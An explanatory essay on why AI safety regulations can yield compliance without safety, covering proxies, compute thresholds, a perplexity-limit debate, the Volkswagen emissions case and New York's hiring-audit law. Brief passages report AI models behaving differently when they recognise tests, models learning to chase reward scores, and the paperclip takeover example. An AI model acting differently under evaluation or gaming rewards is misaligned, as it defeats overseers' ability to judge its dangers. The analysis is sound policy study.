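# How AI safety rules can produce compliance without safety, and how incentives can be designed to prevent it

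## What a safety rule is meant to do and the points at which it can fail

An AI safety rule is a requirement meant to reduce the harm done by artificial intelligence. Governments, or groups of companies by agreement, set these rules for those who build or use the technology. A few rules forbid a particular use. Most require firms to do something that is expected to reduce harm but may not, such as test a system or publish a plan. Regulatory misalignment occurs when a rule fails to reduce the harm it targets, or damages other public goals while reducing that harm.

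Rules of this kind are recent. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the state and publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with the president on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in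 general.

### From a goal to an outcome

Suppose a legislature fears that chatbots will help someone make a biological weapon. Its goal is for fewer people to get such help. Inspectors can't enforce a goal, so the legislature writes a requirement that before releasing a model, a developer must ask it 1,000 dangerous questions and show that it gives usable help on no more than five. The developer runs the test and writes a report, which is the evidence. An outside laboratory, the checker, reads the report and may repeat part of the test. If the model fails, the regulator blocks the release or fines the developer, which is the consequence. The outcome, which comes last, is the change in the actual risk of an attack, not the reports filed or the tests passed.

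The rule can fail at each step. The score on 1,000 questions is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk the rule is meant to reduce, and it may not track that risk. The write-up may make the test results look better than they were. The laboratory's check is a third-party audit, and if the developer chose the laboratory and pays it, the laboratory has a reason to be lenient. The fine may be smaller than the profit from an early release. At every step, the developer knows more about its model and its own conduct than the regulator does. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and it is the starting point of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested parties with private information produce a chosen result.

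### Four ways to fail

The most obvious failure is disobedience, as when the developer releases an updated model without repeating the test or falsifies the results. Disobedience is harder to identify when the rule lets the developer decide whether it is covered. If a test report is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer broke the rule or judged itself exempt, a situation called null compliance.

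In other cases the developer obeys the rule but the outcome does not change. The developer might train the model to refuse those 1,000 questions, while the model still answers them when they are reworded. Meeting the letter of a requirement without affecting the outcome is box-ticking. Sociologists of law call it symbolic compliance when a whole organisation works this way, with policies, offices and documents that signal obedience to a law without changing what the organisation does. A rule can also fail when the test is excellent and the developer is sincere, because an attacker can use a model that nobody tested.

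A rule can also reduce safety. A developer may treat a passed test as proof of safety and stop the monitoring it used to do voluntarily. Or the cost of testing may drive out the independent researchers who would have found the next flaw.

Lastly, a rule may reduce the harm but defeat other goals. For example, to be certain of passing, the developer might make its model refuse every question about viruses, so that vaccine researchers lose a tool along with the attacker. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether the rule has failed, because they place different values on preventing attacks and helping research.

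These failures need different remedies. More inspectors would help if firms are disobeying the rule, but not if the rule's test measures the wrong thing. In that case they might even do harm, because they would push firms harder towards the wrong target.

### Three kinds of requirement

The legislature in the example chose to set a score, but it had other options. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes measures, such as installing a particular filter on answers about pathogens. A performance-based rule, like the 1,000-question test, sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to study its own risks and plan for them, and usually to follow the plan, without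 prescribing the measures.

Which one fits depends, on their account, mostly on how much it costs the government to measure the harm and how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time. Prescribed measures suit a stable industry where firms work in much the same way. Required performance suits harms that the government can measure cheaply, either directly or through a proxy that tracks them well. The case for planning is strongest where the harm is hard to measure and the firms are varied or fast-changing, because each firm knows its own processes better than any official does.

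Food safety shows the reasoning. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that does not detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to map their production, find each point where they could control a hazard, set and monitor a limit there, and record what they did when they exceeded it. The plants choose the limits and do not need approval for their plans beforehand, but inspectors can read the plans, take samples, and find a violation if a plan is inadequate or bad meat leaves the plant.

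Advanced AI looks like a strong candidate for required planning, because methods change within months and the worst harms are rare and hard to measure. SB 53 relies heavily on planning for roughly this reason, while the EU AI Act mixes all three kinds of rule. But Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of planning "just potential". A firm that does not share the public goal can write a good plan and skip the expensive parts. Some laws permit this. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to carry it out, and the public is not allowed to read it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can do some good but are too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

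### What to count

Coglianese also distinguishes three things people measure to judge whether regulation works: activity, such as rules adopted or inspections made; behaviour, meaning whether firms do what the rule requires; and outcome, meaning the change in the problem itself. He regards outcome as almost always the best indicator. In the chatbot example, these would be the number of test reports the regulator received, the share of new models that developers actually tested, and the change in the risk of an attack. Most indices of AI governance measure activity, by counting laws and strategies.

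Regulators of catastrophic risks have a decent excuse for not judging a rule by its outcomes, because disasters are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1% a year without a rule and 0.5% with a rule that works. The probability of ten years without an attack is then 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, if the rule does nothing, and 0.995¹⁰, about 95%, if it works. A decade without an attack is only about 1.05 times as likely under the working rule as under the useless one, so it is very weak evidence that the rule works. Regulators therefore have to rely on behaviour and proxies, and on near misses where firms report them. A worthless rule can also survive for a long time because its failure is so hard to detect. Hiring bias happens often enough to measure, so the excuse does not cover a law like New York's.

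### "AI regulation has its own alignment problem"

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article, is the fullest treatment of how AI rules miss their purpose. Its title borrows from AI research, where the alignment problem is the worry that a system will pursue something other than what people want. In a standard example, a chief executive short of paperclips orders a powerful AI to make as many as possible, and it kills everyone for the raw material. The executive valued productivity, the AI's objective was to make paperclips, and its behaviour served no one. A regulator likewise starts with a value, writes an objective, and gets some behaviour from firms.

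Regulatory mismatch, or "vertical misalignment", occurs when a rule's objective does not serve the value behind it, or when the resulting behaviour does not. One example is differential privacy, a method that adds statistical noise to data to hide any one person's presence in it. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. In the simplest version, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, which gives real protection. With ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. A law that requires differential privacy without specifying epsilon allows either value.

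Value conflict, or "horizontal misalignment", is a clash between goals that a law treats as compatible. For example, checking whether a system disadvantages a racial group requires data on race, but privacy law requires agencies to collect as little personal data as they can. When a presidential order required US agencies to assess racial disparities in their programmes, 21 of 25 reported data problems that hindered the work. A rule that requires AI to be private, fair, explainable and accurate therefore leaves the firm or agency to choose between these goals when they conflict.

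Mismatch covers rules that change nothing or backfire, and value conflict covers rules whose burdens defeat other goals. Guha and colleagues discuss disobedience under another heading, feasibility. For each of the four tools that dominated American proposals, they ask whether the technical means of compliance exist and whether any agency has the staff to check.

| Tool | What the firm must do | Does the public see the information? | Needed before release? |
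|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the public about a system | Yes | No |
| Registration | Give the government details of a system | No | Yes |
| Licensing | Meet set criteria and obtain permission | Sometimes | Yes |
| Auditing | Let an auditor verify that a system meets a standard | No | No |

Disclosure is harder than it looks, because it arguably works only when readers can understand the information, act on it and trust that someone has verified it. The US government's own record on disclosure is poor. A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its use of facial recognition on travellers.

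The government can use registration to learn who is building what, provided that the criteria track the risk and someone enforces them. Weak enforcement may have undermined a similar requirement for clinical trials. Sponsors must post results in a federal database, but a study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in violation. Officials had avoided punishing anyone, although late sponsors can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Hedge funds, however, misreported less once they had to register.

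The paper is most critical of licensing. A regulator would have to define safety in advance for models that have no fixed task and change with every update, and the burden could shut out everyone but the largest companies. The Food and Drug Administration runs something close to a licensing scheme for AI medical devices, and had approved 950 by August 2024, but those devices have narrow uses. The paper concludes that audits can be effective but are expensive, and are only as good as the auditor's independence and access allow.

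Because information is lacking, they recommend outside audits under government oversight and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They advise against creating a single new AI agency. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by the same group, says that without good information about harms and risks, misalignment is "almost assured".

The article's case is weaker because much of its evidence comes from other fields, as AI rules had hardly begun to operate. It also sets politics aside, which matters for its advice to ask first whether a rule outside AI would do better. Its main example is biological weapons. In 2023, MIT students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia and argued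 that checks on laboratories might achieve more than limits on models. They may be right, but if a legislature will not pass the laboratory rule, the alternative to an imperfect AI rule is no rule at all. The comparison with Wikipedia is also out of date. It is still right to ask how much danger a model adds to what is already available, but the answer may well have changed because today's models are far more capable than those of 2023.

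### Where the comparison with AI systems breaks

Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, examines the EU AI Act as if it were an advanced AI system, applying four failure modes from alignment research. Proxy gaming means exploiting a measurable stand-in to look successful. Reward hacking means optimising an imperfect measure until true performance suffers. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of an objective while missing its point. Goal drift means gradually moving away from the original aim.

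An invented scenario illustrates each kind of failure. A face-recognition system keeps its accuracy score high by processing only clear, well-lit images, and does badly in a crowd. A recruitment tool scores well on accuracy and non-discrimination by matching keywords, so it picks the applicants who are best at filling their CVs with keywords. Teaching software is built to develop the whole student, but after priorities shift it ends up producing marketable graduates. The scenarios are plausible, but they are not evidence that the Act has failed in any of these ways.

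The comparison needs adjusting, because in most of these cases a developer or its software does the gaming and the law supplies the target. A statute is therefore more like a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system during training, and the regulated firm is more like the system. The analogy then holds quite well. A capable optimiser facing a fixed, measurable target will find the gap between the target and its purpose, and tends to find more of that gap the harder it tries.

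The comparison between laws and reward functions fails in other ways. A law has many authors, who may have voted for it for opposite reasons, so there may be no single intention behind it. A court can read a statute in light of its purpose and reject a clever literal reading, which a reward function cannot do. Firms lobby over the wording of the laws they must follow, whereas an AI system in ordinary training has no say in how its developers score it. Legislators can amend a law once they see firms gaming it, but a parliament can take years to notice a bad rule and years more to change it, while a training run may correct a system many thousands of times in a day.

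## Tests and thresholds that stop tracking the danger

A regulator deciding whether a model may be released can't wait to see whether it causes a disaster. It needs a number that is available before the release, that an inspector can check, and that means the same thing for every firm. That number is a proxy for the danger, such as a test score or the amount of computing used in training.

A proxy may track the risk quite well before anyone attaches a reward to it. In the chatbot example, a developer whose model refused nearly all of the 1,000 dangerous questions had probably trained it to be careful about pathogens in general, so it would refuse most other dangerous questions too. Once a good score brings permission to sell, developers look for the cheapest way to raise the score, which may or may not reduce the risk. The regulator sees scores improve across the industry but can't tell from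 the scores alone how much of the improvement reflects lower risk.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, while advising the Bank of England. Central banks had noticed that the quantity of money moved in step with spending and prices, so they tried to control prices by setting targets for money. The relationship then broke down, partly because banks and their customers moved funds into forms that the official measure left out. Goodhart's law, roughly as he put it, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, wrote the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

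Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong. Drivers who have been drinking want to pass a blood-alcohol test, but the test still works because the only practical way to lower the reading is to have less alcohol in the blood. How much less reliable a proxy becomes depends on how easily people can change it without changing what it is meant to measure.

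### Effort moves to what is measured

A proxy can also do damage when nobody cheats and the test is accurate. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper about how employers should pay workers. In their model, a worker has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others. Strong rewards for the measured tasks then draw effort away from the unmeasured ones.

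Suppose a developer has ten safety staff, split evenly between two hazards. A required test covers the first, say help with biological weapons, but no test covers the second, say theft of the model. Each person reduces risk by 2 points when working on the tested hazard and by 4 when working on the untested one. A new rule then rewards only work on the tested hazard, and all ten staff move to it.

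| | Staff on tested hazard | Staff on untested hazard | Reported score | Total risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 5 | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 + (5 × 4) = 30 |
| After the rule | 10 | 0 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 |

The reported score doubles while total risk reduction falls by a third.

The result depends on which hazard is tested and whether the firm moves existing staff or hires new ones. If the tested hazard were the one worth 4 points a person, the same move would raise total risk reduction from 30 to 40. If the firm answered the rule by hiring five more people and left the others where they were, the total would also be 40. So a narrow test does harm when it draws people away from more valuable work. The regulator often can't tell whether this has happened, because it doesn't measure the value of the untested work.

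Holmström and Milgrom's mathematics gives a condition for when a reward is worth having. If the second task can't be measured at all, the best reward for the first has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little extra effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder extra effort on the unmeasured task makes further effort on that same task. When staff can switch freely between the two tasks, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is close to 1. With the numbers above, the expression is about 2 − 4 = −2, so no positive reward for the test score helps. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for rewarding the score gets stronger. That might happen if the logs a firm keeps to catch would-be bomb-makers also helped it catch thieves.

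The model assumes that the firm does some unmeasured work without a reward, as the developer here does when it assigns five people to preventing theft. That seems reasonable, since a developer has its own reasons to stop anyone from stealing its AI model. If a firm would otherwise do nothing about either hazard, even a narrow test is an improvement.

A regulator can weaken the reward or find a way to measure the neglected task. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that people doing hard-to-measure work have no measured work to shift their effort to. In the example, a rule that kept five named people on theft would prevent the loss, but it would dictate how the firm organises itself and might suit some firms badly.

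### Volkswagen's laboratory test

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and its diesel cars are the best-known example of a product built to recognise its own safety test. American rules limited a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, to 0.07 grams a mile. To certify a model, technicians put a car on rollers in a laboratory and measured its exhaust while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule was public and the same for every manufacturer, which made the results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise.

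From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. These readings could reveal an emissions test, because a car tested on rollers turns its wheels without being steered. The software ran the emission controls fully when the readings matched a test but cut them back on the road, which avoided drawbacks such as extra fuel use or wear on the exhaust filter.

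The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the gap by accident while trying to show European regulators how clean diesels could be under stricter American rules. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and they published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

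Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults caused the difference and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after officials threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models, the company admitted that it had installed the software. It was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Later that month the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, without saying in advance what the tests would be. From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test. It had been preparing that change before the scandal, because the problem was wider than one company. The same research group had found in 2014 that modern European diesels emitted, on average, about seven times the limit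 on the road. At first the new test allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but carmakers could no longer pass with a car that was clean only in the laboratory.

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this had become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

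### Why legislators count operations

Some proxies determine which models a law covers. For the most advanced AI, legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations, and it places extra duties on the providers of such models. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, ten times as many. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold as SB 53 to determine which developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

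Compute has several advantages as a threshold measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the law can apply before the model exists. Compute is a single number that does not depend on anyone's choice of test questions. For a given method, models trained with more compute have also generally performed better. And large amounts of compute are so expensive that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without the law having to exempt them.

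In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute thresholds should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. What the developer has to do should then depend on the results of that examination. Missing a dangerous model at the first stage is much worse than flagging a harmless one, because the examination will clear the harmless model, but nobody will look at the dangerous one again.

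Governor Gavin Newsom of California objected to using compute as the threshold in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, reported that his main complaint was that the bill covered all large models and ignored high-risk smaller ones. The experts he then commissioned agreed that size alone was not enough and wanted the law to consider risk evaluations and how widely people use a model. SB 53 was meant to carry out their advice, but the legislature kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold for deciding what the law covers and added only a revenue test for the heavier duties.

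### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including models that set new records for capability. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed this in December of that year in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In early 2025, Anthropic had told the newsletter One Useful Thing, for the article *A new generation of AIs*, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not reached 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger. Capability did grow, but training compute grew less than that remark suggested.

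The reason he gives is better algorithms, which get more ability out of each operation. These improvements can quickly make a fixed threshold less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the European threshold as well.

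Unlike Volkswagen, Anthropic did not have to game anything, because every developer wants to save on training costs. The threshold was based on the assumption that a firm could not build a very capable model without a very large training run, and that assumption has weakened. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, also reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and later rounds of training all require it. A company's total compute may therefore be a better measure of its capabilities than the size of one run, but neither law uses it as a threshold.

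A model's compute total also depends on what each law counts. SB 53 counts the first training run and later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The preamble to the EU Act also mentions generating synthetic training data. A developer that uses a lot of compute on one model to generate training data for a smaller one could therefore get different totals for the smaller model under the two laws.

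Anthropic (2026) had already proposed a lower threshold in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which was written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The money tests are useful because better algorithms do not erode them in the same way. But developers must also meet the compute test, so a rich company with a very efficient model could still be left uncovered. Anthropic partly allows for this by proposing a yearly review and suggesting that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

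Lowering the compute threshold tenfold would delay the problem by about two years at the illustrative rate above. It would also cover older and weaker models from other firms, which is tolerable if compute really is only a first filter and the next step takes little effort.

### What the laws do about smaller models

The harm from a badly placed threshold depends on how the law treats models below it, and the two statutes differ more on this than a reader would expect from comparing their numerical thresholds.

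| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of exceeding it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | The law applies; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| Duties for models below it | Basic documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones | None for the model; the state encourages incident reports |
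| Can officials bring in a dangerous smaller model? | Yes, the European Commission can designate it | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission | The legislature |

The Commission can designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's abilities, training data and number of users. Europe therefore uses compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, as a quick first filter, with a second route for models that the filter misses. But the second route depends on what the Commission knows, and a developer has little reason to draw attention to a small model that is surprisingly capable.

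California's legislature considered a more flexible approach and dropped it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, lists the changes made to answer opponents. One excluded models below the compute threshold, and another removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and only the legislature can adopt them. This makes the threshold slow to change in a field where it can go out of date within a year or two, though there is a reasonable case that elected members should decide whom a law covers.

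The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure. Until the legislature acts, a developer can release a record-setting model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing the safety report that SB 53 would require of a weaker model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶. The developer may still publish one out of habit or because its customers expect it.

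### Perplexity as a replacement

If compute no longer tracks ability, a regulator might try to measure something closer to ability itself. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made such a proposal in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads a passage and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm, also called the loss:

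loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

Pachocki argues that new abilities have kept appearing as this number fell. On OpenAI's own test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which value, which he takes as a reason for caution about the next range, around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each one until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

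The measure has one clear advantage over compute, which is that better algorithms show up in it. Its main gap, which Pachocki concedes, is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, and this can add a great deal of ability without improving prediction. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index:

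| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and capability also looks unstable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that capability scores did not speed up as much.

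Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity is easy to game. Firms usually want to look good on a test, but under a limit on ability they would want to look weak. In some of his examples, reported by 机器之心, a developer could change how it winds down the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) late in training, or add a second training objective, and so record a worse loss without ending up with a worse product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. To look weak on a broad test of finished models, a firm would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching the lie. This is the same point as the blood-alcohol example, and I think it is his strongest argument.

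Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z would make the loss infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but Larsen et al. expect subtler ones. To catch them, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some cases would have no clear answer, such as a developer that switches to a different training objective for good technical reasons and gets a worse loss as a side effect.

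A limit on pretraining could also shift effort as Holmström and Milgrom describe. Kaplan expects that developers would put more into reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He cites four recent Claude models. Those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests, with the misbehaviour score falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the most aware of being tested. Kaplan's company would be subject to any such limit, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and neither is Pachocki.

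Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a perplexity limit, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could amend the standard as people found ways around it. Their support is conditional on a reasonable third party judging whether a developer has kept to the limit. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who that third party would be.

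## Rules whose reach the regulated firm decides: New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Whether an employer must obey it depends on how much weight the employer gives the software, and usually only the employer knows that. A compute threshold at least applies to every firm in the same way, because a developer's opinion of its own model does not change how much compute it used. Two research teams and the state's auditors have examined how the New York law works in practice.

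The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires the yearly bias audit to be "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must post the audit summary on its website and tell applicants that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

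The law sets no limit on bias. If an audit shows that a tool advances white applicants at twice the rate of black applicants, the employer complies by posting the figures. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that, according to the city's guidance, employers need not act on the results. Other laws still forbid discrimination. There is no central register, so anyone comparing employers must search their websites one at a time. The audits need not cover age or disability. The software's makers have no duties under the law, largely because a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software firms elsewhere.

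The hope was that publicity would reduce bias without a legal limit on it. Applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then demand fairer ones from their suppliers.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, then:

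men: 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would be 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, so the ratio alone does not establish whether a method illegally discriminates. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not mention the rule.

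Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Few employers advance half of their applicants, so this method can miss a large disparity. Suppose that 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 0.92 for the women. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.43.

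### Same software, different duties

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring. In April 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, issued final rules that narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as through a recruiter's judgment.

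Two banks could buy the same program to score job applicants and have different duties under the law. If the first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and gives 30% each to an interview and work experience, it must pay for an audit, publish it and notify applicants. If the second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, and never lets the score overrule them, it has no duties under the law, although any bias in the program is the same. Few employers write down weights like these. A recruiter who glances at a score while reading a CV may not know how much it mattered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge what the employer says about it.

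In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, one lawyer said that several clients had put audits aside after the final rules came out, because they had enough human involvement in hiring to fall outside the definition. The clients may well have been right that the definition didn't cover them.

The narrow definition avoids wasting money on audits of tools that hardly affect decisions, and the exemption gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But a score can decide who gets a job even if it isn't the most heavily weighted factor. If most applicants to the second bank have similar experience and interview about equally well, their ranking will depend mainly on the 30% that comes from the software.

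*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. The law would then cover some tools that employers mostly ignore, and somebody would have to pay for those audits. But an inspector could tell from the product itself whether an audit was due.

### What 391 employers published

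Wright and colleagues carried out the first large check on the law, about four months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
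| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. About 5% had published a report, but the share among employers in general is probably lower, because the researchers had added to their list some employers whose audits they already knew about. However, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

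The data do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because nobody outside the firms knows how many employers the law covers. The compliance rate is the number of employers that comply divided by the number covered. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 reports would mean that about 90% complied. If 300 did, the rate would be 6%. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, and they list seven possible reasons for a missing document, some of them innocent.

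| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but it must still put the audit summary online |
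| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the summary must be easy to find |

The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audit reports that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered, so a published report does not prove that the law applies.

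Some evidence points to the less innocent reasons. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

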